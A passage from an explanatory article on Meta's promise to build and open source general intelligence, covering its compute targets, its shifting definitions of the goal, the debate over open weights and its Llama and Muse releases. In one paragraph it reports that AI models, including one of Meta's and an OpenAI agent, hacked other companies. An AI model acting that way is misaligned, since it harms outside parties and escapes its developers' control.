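The total of 600,000 H100-equivalents is more certain, with about a 90% chance that Meta owned enough chips to reach it. Many different mixes of chips could add up to that total, so a shortage of H100s alone would not have made Meta miss it. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the AMD purchases, for which Omdia is almost the only source, and from Meta's unpublished rule for converting other chips to H100-equivalents. If only chips that were installed and running count, Meta more likely than not fell a little short, and Epoch's range implies about a 40% chance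 that it reached 600,000.

### Meta's computing power in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned the equivalent of 2.31 million H100s at the end of 2025, nearly four times the 600,000 Zuckerberg had targeted for the end of 2024.

By October 2026, a single Meta cluster was approaching the size of the whole fleet Zuckerberg had forecast, and may have passed it. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes the cluster, called Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, on a site that had been running ordinary web traffic two years before. Meta has finished the first phase and used it to train its Muse models. Prometheus now links hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings so that they work as one machine. Its first chips were Blackwells of a kind that Epoch counts as 2.53 H100s each, so about 237,000 of them would equal 600,000 H100s. Meta plans to expand Prometheus to roughly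 1 million GPUs, which would be equivalent to at least 2.5 million H100s.

The target can also be compared with Meta's plans in terms of electricity, which avoids converting between chips. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 needs about 1.45 kilowatts, including the computing equipment around it, so 600,000 of them would draw nearly 0.9 gigawatts. Meta reportedly plans to build up to 14 gigawatts, about sixteen times as much.

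## General intelligence and the promise to open source it

Zuckerberg never said how anyone could tell when Meta had built general intelligence. He told Heath in January 2024 that people could "quibble" over whether it meant human-level intelligence, something a little beyond it or a far-off superintelligence. He cared more about its breadth. He expected general intelligence to arrive gradually, and doubted that any particular threshold would feel "that profound".

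Zuckerberg's reasons for wanting general intelligence do suggest a rough test for it. He had said that Meta's products needed reasoning, planning, coding and memory, so Meta would succeed once it had a system that did all four well enough for people to rely on it every day. Coding was not an obvious choice, because few people ask coding questions in WhatsApp, but Zuckerberg told Heath that Meta had taught Llama 2 to code anyway and found that this helps a model understand logic and the structure of knowledge. This test is easier than matching a person at most cognitive tasks, but Meta would still decide what counts as "well enough".

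### Objections to the goal

Axios objected that none of the companies pursuing AGI could say how it would know it had succeeded. It likened them to Potter Stewart, the US Supreme Court justice who said he knew pornography when he saw it. People soon take each new ability for granted, so AGI judged this way may always seem just out of reach. A company without a test can also declare success whenever it likes. Zuckerberg's emphasis on breadth solves neither problem, because he did not say how broad a system had to be to qualify.

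David Thiel, chief scientist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, called the general intelligence part of the plan "just as vaporous as the 'metaverse'", according to Silicon UK's *Meta Criticised Over ‘Irresponsible’ AI Plans*. That is a fair criticism of the wording, but weak evidence that Meta wasn't serious, since the company had already lost tens of billions of dollars on the metaverse.

LeCun had long doubted that language models could reach human-level intelligence, and in the week of the announcement he told an audience in Davos that AI was "nowhere near" it. He said a ten-year-old can learn in one go to clear a dinner table and load the dishwasher, while no robot could come close, and he attributed this to the robots' limited intelligence rather than their hardware. He would be happy if researchers built something as smart as a cat by the end of his career. His examples involve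 physical skill, which was not among the abilities Zuckerberg had listed. Language models have since improved at reasoning and coding much faster than LeCun's remarks suggested they would. His objection is therefore stronger against human-level AI in general than against the assistant Zuckerberg wanted to build.

### From general intelligence to personal superintelligence

By mid-2024 Zuckerberg was talking about the goal differently. In an interview with the YouTuber Kane Sutter, he said it was "a pretty big turnoff" when people in the industry spoke of building "one true AI", as if they thought they were "creating God". He expected many AIs, just as people use many apps. Siegler, in *Talking His Own Facebook*, pointed out that this contradicted some of what Zuckerberg had told Heath, and suggested this might be why he now avoided the phrase "general intelligence". The contradiction is only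 partial, because a company can build a broadly capable model and let others turn it into thousands of different assistants, which was roughly the plan for Llama.

In mid-2025, Zuckerberg adopted a grander term, superintelligence. In the memo that created Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Fortune published in full, he wrote that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and that Meta's aim was "personal superintelligence for everyone". Fortune took the term to mean AI that performs beyond human level at most cognitive tasks. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’*, called it vague and defined it more strictly, as AI that vastly surpasses people in virtually every domain. Zuckerberg did not define it, and "personal" describes whom the system would serve, not what it could do.

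In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg described an AI for everyone that would know them well and help them reach their goals, create things and be better friends, probably through glasses. Goldman found this "strangely small" compared with the billions Meta was spending. The assistant is much the same as the one in the January 2024 video, so the new name changed Meta's stated ambition more than its product plans.

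Bosworth later dropped another part of the original idea, that a single model would do everything. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*, that the era of one model equally good at everything had ended around the launch of Llama 3. Products now use several models, with an expensive one only for hard tasks. Breadth was still the aim, but a collection of models could provide it. Bosworth described personal superintelligence as specific capability for Meta's products, "not just general intelligence".

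Meta came closest to measuring breadth in October 2026 with *Muse Wonder* (2026), which introduced two models that Meta called its most capable. Meta compared scores on the kinds of task it had concentrated on late in training with scores on tasks it had not targeted. At a given score on the targeted tasks, the larger model, Muse Wonder Full, did better on the untargeted ones than results from the earlier Muse Spark 1.3 would predict. Meta attributed this to the larger base model. The comparison is a reasonable way to test whether ability carries over to new problems, and it partly answers Axios. But Meta chose the tasks, and it set no score at which a model would count as general.

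### The argument for openness

Zuckerberg argued for open release in his interview with Heath, claiming that very valuable AI tends to end up in few hands, that opening it spreads the opportunity and value more evenly, and that the models companies had deployed so far had done no catastrophic damage.

Few of Zuckerberg's critics dispute the danger of concentrated control over AI. As evidence of it, he said that companies had stopped publishing their work once they saw how valuable it was, an obvious reference to OpenAI. Open sourcing a model lets many people use it, but one company still decides whether to release it. Andrew Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey's Institute for People-Centred AI, objected to Meta having that power. In remarks quoted by Futurism, he said that open sourcing AGI could be "world-saving or catastrophic" and that countries should make such decisions together, "not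 in the boardroom of a tech giant".

Some supporters of open models distrusted Meta for a similar reason. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that open source AI was important, but argued that if everyone used AI designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if the systems were fully open. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes Lane as hoping for "as much competition as possible". Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) also accepted the argument for open AI but called Zuckerberg the last person to trust with it. These objections concern relying on one supplier of open models, and do not show that closed models would spread power better.

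The claim that openness spreads benefits is harder to defend, because openness also spreads the means of doing harm. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton and a member of the UN's advisory body on AI, called the plan "so irresponsible" and warned of what such technology could do in the wrong hands. Her earlier comparison of Llama 2's release to giving people a template for a nuclear bomb was exaggerated, since Llama 2 offered nothing like a bomb-maker's instructions. Her objection to open AGI was more careful. She thought AGI was many years away and wanted governments to use that time to decide how to regulate it.

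Zuckerberg gave his fullest reply in *The Future is for Everyone*, a Meta essay he signed on 10 August 2026. He wrote that someone with the only superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, defenders would use theirs to fix every system. He added that police and armies would have more computing power than criminals, so they could get more out of the same models. He cited open source software, which he said had proved more secure because more people could find its flaws and users could easily upgrade. He also proposed that AI companies give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it could protect critical systems before release.

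The comparison with software holds better for defenders than for attackers. A bank will install the latest version of a program for security, but someone misusing an AI model has no reason to replace it with a safer one, and Meta cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Some harms also take longer to remedy than others. Engineers can patch software within days of finding a flaw, but a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute.

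On biological weapons, Zuckerberg wrote that people had been able to make harmful compounds for decades and had rarely done so. He wanted governments to control dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster, and said he would change course if harmful examples began to appear. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* replied that he had no answer for a harm "we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. The columnist disclosed having a fiancé who works at Anthropic, but the objection holds regardless. Waiting for examples makes sense only if the first one is survivable and Meta can still respond to it, and with open weights Meta may be able to do very little.

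Zuckerberg's third claim was true in January 2024, but Llama 2 could not do much damage, so its safe release was weak evidence that a far more capable model could be released safely. By August 2026, AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies at least three times, which led Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute to ask why Meta thought it could control something far more capable. These incidents show that developers cannot yet reliably contain their own systems. Platformer thought that called for more caution about releasing models to everyone. The incidents are not an argument for closed models in particular, since an internal OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and Zuckerberg noted that the company had used open models to repair the weaknesses.

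By then Zuckerberg's argument relied less on the safety record than on the balance of power. He said in Axios' *Zuckerberg* that he was "personally more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks others raised. He applied the idea even to controlling AI, arguing that many agents serving many people would keep one another in check.

His own example of self-improving AI shows a gap in this argument. He wrote that such a system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. With 1% of the world's computing power, it would then have roughly as much intelligence as everyone else combined, and with 10% it would have eleven times as much. Zuckerberg's solution was for companies to devote the "significant majority" of their computing power to people's goals, but that is not enough unless everyone else gets the efficiency gains too. Publishing them would help, but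 he did not commit Meta to that.

Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* raised a problem with Zuckerberg's goal of having each agent share its user's values rather than the company's, within legal and safety limits. Some users value harassment or misinformation, and Meta does not hold its open models even to the rules of its own social networks.

### The conditions on the promise

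In the video, Zuckerberg's one condition was that Meta would open source general intelligence as widely as it "responsibly" could. He was more guarded with Heath, saying Meta would "generally want to lean towards open source" but only while that made sense and was safe and responsible, and adding that "you don't want to be locked into doing something because you said you would." In April 2024 he told Patel that Meta would not open source a model if its abilities changed qualitatively and releasing it no longer seemed responsible.

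The two versions would let Meta do different things. Suppose Meta built general intelligence, judged that releasing the weights was safe, and kept them closed in order to sell access. That would break the promise in the video, because Meta's reason would have nothing to do with responsibility. It would be compatible with the version Zuckerberg gave Heath, since a company can easily decide that giving away a profitable product no longer makes sense. Hardly anything could break that version, because Zuckerberg was saying what he expected to want.

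It would be fairer to judge Zuckerberg by the standard he applied to others. He had criticised companies that shared their work until it became valuable and then stopped. If Meta did the same, it would be hard to say the promise had been kept, even if its conditions allowed Meta to stop.

### What Meta released

Meta followed the promise most closely in July 2024, when it released the weights of Llama 3.1, including its largest model, under Meta's own licence. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, which affected only a few very large companies. The licence also allowed developers, for the first time, to use the model's output to improve other models. Nolan (2025) notes in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* that many people say Llama does not meet the strict definition of open source.

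Zuckerberg published the letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* the same day. He predicted that open models would overtake closed ones, as the Linux operating system had overtaken closed versions of Unix. He repeated his point about concentrated power and added the commercial argument that open models would keep Meta from depending on a rival's technology. Giving them away cost Meta little, he said, because its business was not selling access to models.

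In April 2025, Meta released the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, but not those of the much larger Behemoth. The license kept the limit of 700 million users and excluded developers based in the European Union. The models disappointed, and critics accused Meta of publishing misleading test scores. Bosworth told Kantrowitz that Meta had put all its new ideas into Llama 3 and "unwittingly killed the pipeline", which left the company behind on reasoning and other techniques.

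Three months later, in his July 2025 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta should share the benefits of superintelligence as broadly as possible, but that it would raise "novel safety concerns" and Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Reporters treated this as a retreat from the 2024 letter. It was a retreat in tone, but he was repeating a condition he had set from the start.

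The larger change came in April 2026, when Meta introduced Muse Spark and kept its weights closed. In the August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", now that Meta Superintelligence Labs was "up and running". His explanation for the pause was the state of the organisation, not safety. He also wrote that even a two-month lead was "incredibly valuable" in AI, which is a reason to delay opening the best models.

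On the day of the essay, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a personal computer. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) lists its licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence with no limit on the size of the user's business. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called the licence "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old".

Meta also promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, and did so on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) describes the release as a reversal. The conditions are in the licence, which has "limited commercial terms" under which "many developers"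 can use the model for free, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

| Model | Date | Weights released? | Licence or access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Yes | Llama 3.1 Community License |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | April 2025 | Yes | Llama 4 Community License |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Announced April 2025 | No | Never released |
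| Muse Spark | April 2026 | No | Meta's own products and services |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Wonder and Wonder Full | 12 October 2026 | No | Muse Code; Wonder also through Meta's API |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Yes | Muse Model License |

With Muse Spark Open, Meta kept part of the promise, but the release also shows how hard "responsibly" is to apply. A small firm can run the model on two desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, without renting anything from Meta. Meta gave the model extra safety training and reported that it met the release thresholds in its risk framework. But Meta published the weights before the full evaluation report, and anyone who can train the model further, as Meta encourages developers to do, may be able to remove the safeguards.

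Zuckerberg had also written in August that no one person should decide how to deploy superintelligence, and that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and check each model against them. This limits his discretion if the directors use this authority. But his voting control lets him choose the directors, and the decision stays in the boardroom, where Rogoyski did not want it.

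Meta gave away its best model in 2024, but in October 2026 it released the weights of Muse Spark Open three days after introducing better models. Muse Wonder's weights cannot have been open then, because Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model. Meta was also selling access to its models by this time, so the commercial reason for open release in the 2024 letter no longer applied.

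Whether this broke the promise depends on what counts as general intelligence. Meta has never announced that it has built general intelligence, and by that standard the promise does not yet apply. But Muse Wonder is a serious candidate by the rough test of January 2024. Meta advertises its memory, coding and persistence on long tasks, and built it for the kind of personal assistant Zuckerberg described. If it qualifies, Meta built general intelligence and first sold access to it. That is close to what Zuckerberg had criticised OpenAI for doing, although Meta still releases strong models and may yet release this one.
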